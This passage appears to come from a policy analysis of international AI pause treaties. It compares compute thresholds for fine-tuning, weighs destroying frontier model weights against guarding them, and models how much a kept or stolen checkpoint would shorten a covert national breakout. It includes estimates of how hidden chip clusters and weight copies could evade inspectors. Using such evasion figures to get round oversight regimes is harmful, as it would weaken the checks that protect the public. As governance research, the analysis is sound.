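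For a checkpoint trained with 10^26 FLOP, a third of the original compute is 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or 330 times what the MIRI draft would allow. The European Commission expects modifiers to exceed this threshold only in exceptional cases, according to its *General FAQ*. Outsiders often don't know how much compute the original model took. In that case, according to Freshfields, another law firm, they should set the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP for models that pose systemic risks and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

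California's SB 53 adds later fine-tuning and other modifications to the original training, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains, and compares the total with its threshold of 10^26. The rules therefore treat the earlier example, a base model of 8 × 10^25 FLOP with another 3 × 10^25 added, very differently:

| Rule | Compute that matters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 3 × 10^25, the new run | Banned, at 300 times the limit |
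| EU, original developer | None | Still the same model |
| EU, outside company | 3 × 10^25, or 38 percent of the original | The company becomes a provider |
| SB 53 | 1.1 × 10^26, the total | The law applies |

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on a substantially modified version of a frontier model, but *More on SB 53*, a critical blog post, objects that the rule is unclear about who is responsible when an unaffiliated company made the changes.

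An earlier California bill, SB 1047, came closer to MIRI's approach. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, it would have covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with compute above a threshold that a new state office would set from 2027. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

Some laws also deal with the routes the MIRI draft leaves open. A recital of the AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data toward a model's training compute. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. A treaty could borrow either idea.

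A limit on further training could not use SB 53's total, which includes the compute a model inherits from earlier training. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, that total would make it illegal to fine-tune any of the 50 to 100 models already above that level, even slightly. Counting only the compute used from the date of the treaty avoids this problem.

### The case for destroying weights

The September 2026 proposal would instead set the permitted level of capability so that a skilled, well-funded team would need two to three years to get from the best permitted models to dangerous ones. A model counts as dangerous here if it can improve itself without human help or can help people carry out biological attacks.

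This proposal is modeled on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. The proposed margin is longer because AI progress is harder to predict than uranium enrichment. An estimated three years might turn out to be one, which would still give governments time to react, whereas an estimated one year might turn out to be only four months.

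The author estimates that AI that can fully improve itself is one to two years away at the current pace, so a pause that kept every existing model would start with too little margin. The author would destroy at least the weights of OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1, but describes this choice as a gut instinct. The authority in charge could order further deletions later. For example, if someone leaked a more efficient training method, the authority might order the strongest remaining model destroyed to restore the margin.

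Most of the work of making weapons-grade uranium goes into the early stages of enrichment, so a stock of partly enriched uranium shortens the path to a bomb, much as a checkpoint shortens a training run. For this reason the deal required Iran to give up nearly all of its stock. The comparison fits better than the proposal suggests, according to which half the uranium for a bomb doesn't speed up enrichment of the other half, whereas a strong AI model speeds up work on the next one.

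Destroying a model also prevents developers from using it for advice on building new ones. Scher and colleagues accept that governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training if AI could substantially automate AI development. In August 2025, they judged that existing models didn't obviously have that ability.

Newer evidence comes from PostTrainBench, which measures how well AI systems can improve an open-weight model without human help. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.9 percent in September 2025 and Opus 4.6 scored 23.2 percent by March 2026. In August, Locus, an agent system from the company Intology, scored 44.7 percent using Opus 5. Given more compute, Locus also trained models that together did better than the official instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-1.7B, which human engineers made.

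This is a small model, and tuning it is far easier than building a frontier one. But the MIRI draft permits post-training on old models, and those models are getting good at doing that work themselves. That strengthens the case for controlling their use, though not necessarily for deleting them.

### Public weights set a floor

Even if developers deleted their private weights, new training could still start from the best public model, because anyone may have a copy of it. The September proposal acknowledges this limit and estimates that public models are six to eight months behind the leading private ones. Finke similarly assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese models, many of which are public.

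Deletion would therefore undo well under a year of progress. Companies that still had their code, data and staff could probably repeat that progress faster than they first made it, as OpenAI did when it retrained its Dota 2 system. Deletion would hold back everyone else more, because they could no longer distill the strongest models or try to steal their weights.

To deal with the floor, the author proposes allowing fewer chips when the permitted weights are more capable. As a rough illustration, a pause that allowed GPT-6 and a certain number of chips might give about the same margin as one that allowed only Fable 5.0 and twice as many chips. If someone published a model above the permitted level, the authority would cut the number of chips that anyone could hold.

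If the two are interchangeable in this way, cutting chips looks like the better choice in most cases, because inspectors can count chips much more easily than copies of a file.

### Hidden copies

The destruction procedure that Scher and colleagues describe applies to chips, not model weights. Even a broken chip counts as working until officials have watched its destruction and recorded it in a certificate. Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which states declared 97 production facilities and verifiably destroyed most of them.

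An inspector could likewise watch a company shred its drives. This would prove that those drives were destroyed, but not that no other copy of the weights existed.

Finding hidden chips is already hard. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can mostly find data centers down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts and need conspicuous cooling equipment. A cluster of 100 fits inside a 12-meter container. They can't rule out a deliberately hidden cluster of even 10,000 to 100,000. They estimate that on the order of a million chips are unaccounted for. Neither satellite images nor electricity records would reveal a copy of the weights on a few stored drives.

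Inspectors would have to rely on what people tell them. The MIRI draft offers whistleblowers asylum, cancels confidentiality agreements that would silence them, and provides for interviews with researchers. A government could use the same measures to look for copies of the weights. They would work best against a company, where many engineers have handled the files, and worst against an intelligence service that had stolen the weights and told only a few people.

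A deletion agreement would give rivals a reason to cheat. If two rivals promise to delete their models and one doesn't, the cheater gains a lead over everybody else, whereas a secret extra copy gives almost no advantage when both keep their models, as under the MIRI draft. Since neither side could check, each might keep a copy out of fear that the other had kept one.

Supporters of deletion can reasonably reply that a cheater would need many chips to train a hidden model further or run it at scale, and would have to hide those too. Deletion could therefore help even if some copies survived, as long as the controls on chips worked. It would also leave thieves fewer places to steal the weights from. But this reply makes deletion a supplement to chip monitoring rather than a substitute, so a government would be least able to rely on deletion where that monitoring fails.

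### What users and researchers would lose

Many people use the strongest models in their work. MIRI argues that a threshold should let the world have the most advanced AI that doesn't substantially increase the risk of catastrophe, and that setting it too low would waste a great deal of value. Destroying models that people already depend on would also make a treaty harder to pass.

Governments can cut off access to a model without destroying its weights. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict access to Fable, the first such order to an AI company, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. It later lifted the restrictions (*AISN #76*). If it had instead ordered the weights destroyed and then reversed the order, Anthropic would have had to train the model again.

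Safety researchers have a particular reason to want the old models kept. Scher and colleagues suggest that a halt might end once alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has had several years of success. Finke considers having a council of experts judge whether it is safe to raise the limits. Researchers could do much of the alignment work on public models, but destroying the weights would remove the closest available models to the systems the council would have to judge.

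How much deletion would matter depends on how hard the models would be to rebuild. If a company could rebuild a deleted model in a few weeks, the loss to users and researchers would be temporary, but so would the gain in safety. If rebuilding took years, both would be much larger. Supporters can't consistently claim both that deletion would long delay a rogue developer and that an authorized developer could easily reverse it.

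### Keeping weights under guard

A treaty could instead require owners to keep frontier weights only in monitored facilities, or to place them in escrow with a third party that releases them under agreed conditions. The policies that Koopmanschap and Barten collected from the eight proposals deal with chips, training runs and people, and none governs where weights are stored.

The MIRI draft does contain some of the necessary parts. Its monitored facilities already have inspectors and cameras, and a treaty could forbid owners from running frontier models anywhere else. Its technical body may request checkpoints from new monitored runs, so it would need secure storage in any case. The draft also mentions moving key AI infrastructure to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the treaty. A treaty could treat the weights the same way.

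The rules on withdrawal show why this might be worth adding. A state that leaves must give 12 months' notice, hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and help certify that it can no longer train or deploy systems above the thresholds. (Finke recommends only four months' notice, under a looser kind of treaty.) The draft doesn't specifically mention the weights, so a state could give up its chips, keep the weights, and resume training from them if it ever obtained new chips.

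Storing the weights under guard would preserve access for users and researchers, and the owner could get the model back when the halt ended. But an owner could hand over one set of weights and secretly keep another. A single store holding several countries' best models would also be a very attractive target for thieves. Each owner could encrypt its weights and split the key among several governments so that no government could use them alone, but those governments would then have to keep cooperating to keep the model running for ordinary users.

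A more modest term would let companies keep the versions they sell but require them to delete the files most useful for further training. Deleting the optimizer state alone would achieve little, since both NVIDIA and the Mila researchers found that a long run hardly needs it. Deleting base models and checkpoints from before the final lowering of the learning rate should do more, because the owner would then have to resume pretraining from a post-trained model, which is probably a worse starting point.

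Researchers who study base models would be worse off under this term, but users would not. Nobody has measured how much it would slow an owner down, and the owner could still use the version still in service to train a student model directly or to generate its training data.

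## How much a kept checkpoint would shorten a breakout

In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development under a set of policies called Plan A. In one branch, China cheats by hiding about 500,000 H100-equivalents from inspectors and using them to work towards superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans in every way. The attempt takes more than a decade.

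One reader could not understand why the secret project would need ten years or more. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), the post that announced the scenario, says that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had not acted. The reader reasoned that the project therefore has only about a year's work left and could start from existing models.

The authors replied that compute drives progress and that a hidden project would have very little of it. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. AI research uses half of them, and the hidden project has 0.5% of that half.

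### A year's work with a two-hundredth of the compute

Most models of AI research assume that compute has diminishing returns. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), an economic model of AI pauses, assumes that quadrupling compute only doubles the pace of progress. By that rule, the project, with a two-hundredth of the compute, would move at about a fourteenth of the pace and take about 14 years to do a year's work, which is close to the scenario's result. If progress were proportional to compute, the same work would take 200 years.

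This rough check compares the project with everyone else's research combined, although rival companies duplicate much of one another's work. The project would have a fortieth of the compute of a single company with a fifth of the research chips, and would need about six years.

The answer also depends on how many chips China could hide. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a contributor to the scenario, says that inspectors could trace about 98.5 percent of existing chips and that a project using the rest would still need more than a decade. But 1.5 percent of 200 million is 3 million chips, six times as many as in the scenario's China branch. By Gan's rule, that many chips would cut the 14 years to about six.

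Half a million is a believable number. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, in violation of US export controls. But hiding chips from inspectors inside the country would be harder than getting them past customs, since many of the smuggled chips presumably sit in ordinary data centers. Larsen (2026), one of the scenario's authors, acknowledges in *Plan A*, a list of open research questions, that the team's members had different intuitions about covert projects and are still very uncertain.

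These estimates all concern the speed of research rather than the starting model. The authors think the starting model matters too, and one of them has written that covert projects would be much more worrying if the deal began after AI could automate coding. In the scenario, the deal begins about a year before that, so the hidden project would presumably start from models that help with research but can't yet do most of it.

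Later checkpoints would be hard to get. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the AIs of the 2030s stay in guarded data centers with connections so slow that copying out the weights would take decades, and guards search people for drives. A hidden project would probably have to use weights copied before these controls were in place.

### The same checkpoint in a small and a large cluster

A checkpoint can save roughly the compute already spent on it and little more. Dividing that compute by the speed of the owner's chips gives the most time it can save on the final run:

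time saved ≤ inherited compute / FLOP per day

The table applies this to a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train from scratch, with chips running at 40 percent of their peak. The last column assumes the party already has a suitable checkpoint and needs to add only 5 percent of that compute, about the share that DeepSeek-R1 added to V3.

| H100-equivalents | From scratch | Continuation at 5 percent |
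|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 years | 5 months |
| 10,000 | 292 days | 15 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 35 hours |
| 500,000 | 6 days | 7 hours |

A project with 1,000 chips would be realistic only with the checkpoint. Without it, training would take eight years. Few secret projects could last that long before they had a working model, and many of the chips would wear out. The checkpoint would cut training to five months, which is an ordinary length for a training run. With 500,000 chips, it would save less than a week.

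A project can also be too small to benefit. The largest cluster that the MIRI draft treaty would leave unmonitored is equivalent to 16 H100s. It would need 500 years for the full training run and 25 years to continue from the kept checkpoint.

The 5 percent is a favorable assumption. It is enough for something like the step from V3 to R1, which greatly improved reasoning on an unchanged base. If the forbidden capability needed ten times as much pretraining as the checkpoint had, 1,000 chips would take 80 years from scratch and at least 72 from the checkpoint. With 500,000 chips, the two runs would take 58 and 53 days.

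Whether a cluster counts as large depends on how much compute went into the checkpoint, and by 2029 half a million chips might be a small cluster. Suppose one company in the scenario has 20 million chips, a fifth of the world's research total, and spends a tenth of a year's compute on its final run. That run takes about 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP. The hidden project, with half a million chips, would need four years to repeat it, but only about ten weeks to train a stolen or retained copy with 5 percent more compute.

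On these assumptions, a kept frontier checkpoint would spare the Chinese project years of work, even though the same chips could rebuild a 10^26 FLOP model in six days. If the project starts from a frontier checkpoint, it must spend nearly all of its decade on research beyond that model's level.

If a government broke the agreement openly, having kept the old weights would make little difference to the final training run, because the run could be short anyway. Larsen relays a criticism by Tom Davidson that Plan A piles up "dry tinder", because the world keeps building chips while rules stop it from using them for the most dangerous research, and developers could redirect the chips quickly if the rules collapsed. With 100 million chips, the run of 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP would take a week.

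### Experiments need compute too

Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. At that ratio, a model with a final run of 10^26 FLOP would take 10^27 FLOP in all. That would take 58 days on a cluster of 500,000 chips, or 80 years on one of 1,000.

Ten times the final run overstates what one model takes, because a year's spending also covers research for later models and products. But the ratio shows why skipping the final run may not save most of a project's spending. A checkpoint holds the results of past experiments, such as a good data mixture and settings that worked, but a party that wants to go beyond the checkpoint still has to run new experiments.

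In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined how much compute it took to develop 36 pretraining innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3. For each one, Barnett added up the FLOP of every model trained for the original paper and noted the capacity of the hardware.

Many of the innovations took very little compute to develop. The experiments behind the Transformer, the network design that nearly all current language models use, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 could now perform in 28 hours. A quarter of the innovations took a negligible amount, because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics and researchers needed only a short trial to check them. Some of these still required many chips at once. For example, ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training state across chips, used hardware equal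 to about 50 H100s.

Barnett then found that about half of the 36 would have been possible under a cap on total operations equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a 2019 model, and about half under a cap of eight H100s. Researchers under a real cap would economize, so it would probably prevent less than these counts suggest.

A team with 1,000 H100s would have had more than a hundred times the hardware needed for half the items on Barnett's list. This weakens the claim that a hidden project must be slow because it has few chips.

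The next innovations may be harder. Among past innovations that needed significant compute, the requirement grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that trend continued to 2028, the median requirement would be 10^24 FLOP. One such innovation would occupy a 1,000-chip cluster for a month, or a 500,000-chip cluster for an hour and a half. Failed ideas, which Barnett's figures leave out, would add to these times.

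The list also counts a minor improvement the same as a major one. One commentator on Plan A guesses that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale, meaning that researchers need a lot of compute to find it or benefit from it. That guess is compatible with Barnett's result if the innovations that need large clusters are also the most valuable. The list also leaves out post-training, where a party with a kept checkpoint would do most of its work. Barnett suggests that post-training experiments may need less compute than pretraining experiments, but thinks this could change as developers spend more on reinforcement learning.

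A small project with a checkpoint could try many new methods, especially those that need little compute and work on an existing model. It would struggle with any method it had to test by pretraining a large model from scratch.

### Which engineering work the weights replace

On a large cluster, preparation time may matter more than training time. A team can't collect trillions of tokens, choose a network design and debug its training software in six days.

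| Work behind a new frontier model | What remains for a party with a kept base model |
|---|---|
| Collecting and cleaning trillions of tokens | Finding new text for the continuation, plus a small sample of old text to replay |
| Choosing the network design, tokenizer and data mixture | Choosing a data mixture for the continuation |
| Tuning the learning rate and other settings | A few trials, many of them possible on small models |
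| Keeping a months-long pretraining run stable | Keeping a much shorter run stable |
| Writing software to train across many chips | Most of it, though for fewer chips |
| Building tasks, graders and software for reinforcement learning | All of it, though the old model can write some of the tasks and answers |
| Evaluating the new model | All of it |
| Finding methods that go beyond the old model | All of it |

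Projects can lose months on the items in the top half of the table. Marin and DeepSeek, for example, both had to repair unstable pretraining runs. Anyone with the finished weights benefits from such repairs without having to know what they were. This helps a thief or a newcomer more than it helps the original developer, which already knows how to avoid most of the old problems.

Post-training has become more important since developers began to rely on reinforcement learning. A kept base model would have cut 47 days from Olmo 3's 56-day schedule, leaving nine days of post-training, but that team had only 1,024 chips. A cluster with hundreds of times as many would shorten those 47 days far more than the post-training, in which the team had to look at results and try again, so a kept base model would save a smaller share of the schedule.

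In a large, well-prepared breakout, the last stages of training are likely to determine how long the breakout takes, and starting from a kept base model does not shorten them. A kept post-trained model helps more because it already has many of the skills those stages teach.

A government planning to cheat could also prepare before the breakout, because collecting text, writing software and building practice tasks don't require a forbidden training run. It could finish most of this work while its chip use still appeared compliant, and would then gain less from having kept the weights. But it would have to hide a large number of engineers for longer.

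### Catching up with a paused leader

Gan models a related question: if two countries pause and the trailing one secretly resumes, how long does it need to catch up? The model measures capability on a scale where 0 means AI can automate machine-learning engineering and 1 means it surpasses human scientists in every field. The trailing country starts slightly below 0, six months behind the leader.

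In the simplest version, the follower's monthly progress has two parts:

progress = a + δ × gap

Here a is the follower's own research. The second part is diffusion, meaning methods that the follower picks up from the leader, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Once the leader stops, the gap shrinks and so does the help from diffusion. The time to catch up is

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δ × gap / a)

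Gan assumes that the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has just stopped. The full version also assumes that compute doubles every six months, even while both countries comply with the pause, so a secret program that starts later has more chips. It catches up in 8.61 months if it starts one year into the pause, and in 5.74 months if it starts two years in.

The follower's starting model does not improve during those two years, so the time falls only because of the extra chips. A treaty that stopped chip production as well as training would stop this decline, at least as modeled.

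The starting capability sets the size of the gap and affects how fast the follower can do its own research, because better models make better research assistants. Gan assumes that the same compute produces progress ten times as fast at the top of the scale as at zero. A country that kept a model from halfway up would therefore do research about three times as fast as one starting at zero.

The secret program always starts from the level its country had reached when the pause began, so Gan takes for granted that the follower keeps its models. The formula gives some idea of what would happen otherwise. Suppose that losing its best models doubled the follower's gap. In the simple version, with a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, δ × gap / a is about 3.9. Doubling it to 7.8 raises the catch-up time to

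12 × ln(8.8) / ln(4.9) ≈ 16 months

The follower loses only four months because the leader's methods spread fastest when the gap is widest. If they stopped spreading, doubling the gap would double the catch-up time. Destroying weights would therefore delay a follower more under an agreement that also kept research secret than under Plan A, which makes it public.

Suppose instead that the follower stole the leader's checkpoint. Gan doesn't model theft, but in these terms the gap would drop to zero at once and the follower would save the entire catch-up time. It would then have nothing left to copy and would depend on its own research, which runs at 0.131 of the leader's full speed at the same capability and date. It would need nearly eight months for progress that the leader could make in one. This immediate catch-up followed by slow progress is roughly what happens in Plan A's China branch.

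These times matter because the other country has to notice the breakout and respond before it loses its lead. Inspectors who took ten months to detect a secret program would be in time at the start of the pause but too late a year into it. In Gan's main example, an agreement stops being worth its monitoring cost once the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, which happens after 18.9 months. If a country needed two months to restart its own program, that point would come after 10.9 months.

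The window is shorter when the two countries are more alike. A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

Gan chose the inputs to illustrate the mechanism and does not claim to have estimated them. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time both come from the AI Futures Project, so the model does not independently test that group's views. Catching up may not be decisive. If the follower broke out at the start of a 36-month pause and the leader waited until the end to restart, the leader would still reach the top of the scale first. The model also treats capability as one number, which combines weights with code, data and skilled people. This is a larger problem for assessing checkpoints, because a country that had lost only its weights would recover faster than one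 that had lost everything.

### The falling cost of retraining

A checkpoint also becomes easier to replace as methods improve. Barnett takes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues the estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. If that continues, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take 10^24 in a little more than four years, and a party could then train it from scratch under the cap in the MIRI draft.

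A small project without a checkpoint could take advantage of this by waiting. If it started now, its 1,000 chips would need eight years. If it waited t years and efficiency improved by a factor of g each year, the total would be

total time = t + 8 / g^t years

With threefold gains, the best plan for a project without a checkpoint is to wait two years and then train for 11 months, which would produce its model after 2.9 years. If the project had a checkpoint and needed to add only 5 percent, it would take five months. The checkpoint would save about two and a half years, instead of the seven and a half that the first table suggests.

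| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute to replace a 10^26 FLOP model after two years | Shortest time from scratch with 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 8 years |
| 1.26-fold | 6 × 10^25 | 7 years |
| 1.58-fold | 4 × 10^25 | 5 years |
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.9 years |
| Tenfold | 10^24 | 1.7 years |

The tenfold row is hypothetical, but algorithmic progress has probably sped up since the 2024 study. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, which Kaplan credits to algorithms. At a tenfold rate, an old checkpoint would soon save too little compute to be of much use, even to a party with very few chips.

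The second and third rows match a scenario that one Plan A author imagined. Governments dismantle the chip supply chain, and a hidden project with about 100,000 chips makes AI training 10 to 100 times as efficient over a decade, or 1.26 to 1.58 times as efficient each year. A smaller project working alone would probably achieve less, and there would be no gain if a research ban held everywhere.

A research ban would therefore make old weights more valuable to a cheater, but this is a poor argument against a ban. Without a ban, a checkpoint would save less time only because a party without one could break out sooner. A party with a checkpoint would also benefit from new methods, since many of them, especially in post-training, work on old models. For example, a new reinforcement learning method could make a five-year-old checkpoint much more capable without further pretraining.

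The MIRI draft restricts research, so a checkpoint kept through its halt would remain hard to replace. Plan A instead publishes research, but tries to make most progress come from larger training runs, because a hidden project can copy a published method but not a data center. If that worked, methods would improve slowly while the official models used more and more compute. A hidden project would then find the newest checkpoints very hard to reproduce and would have more reason to steal one.
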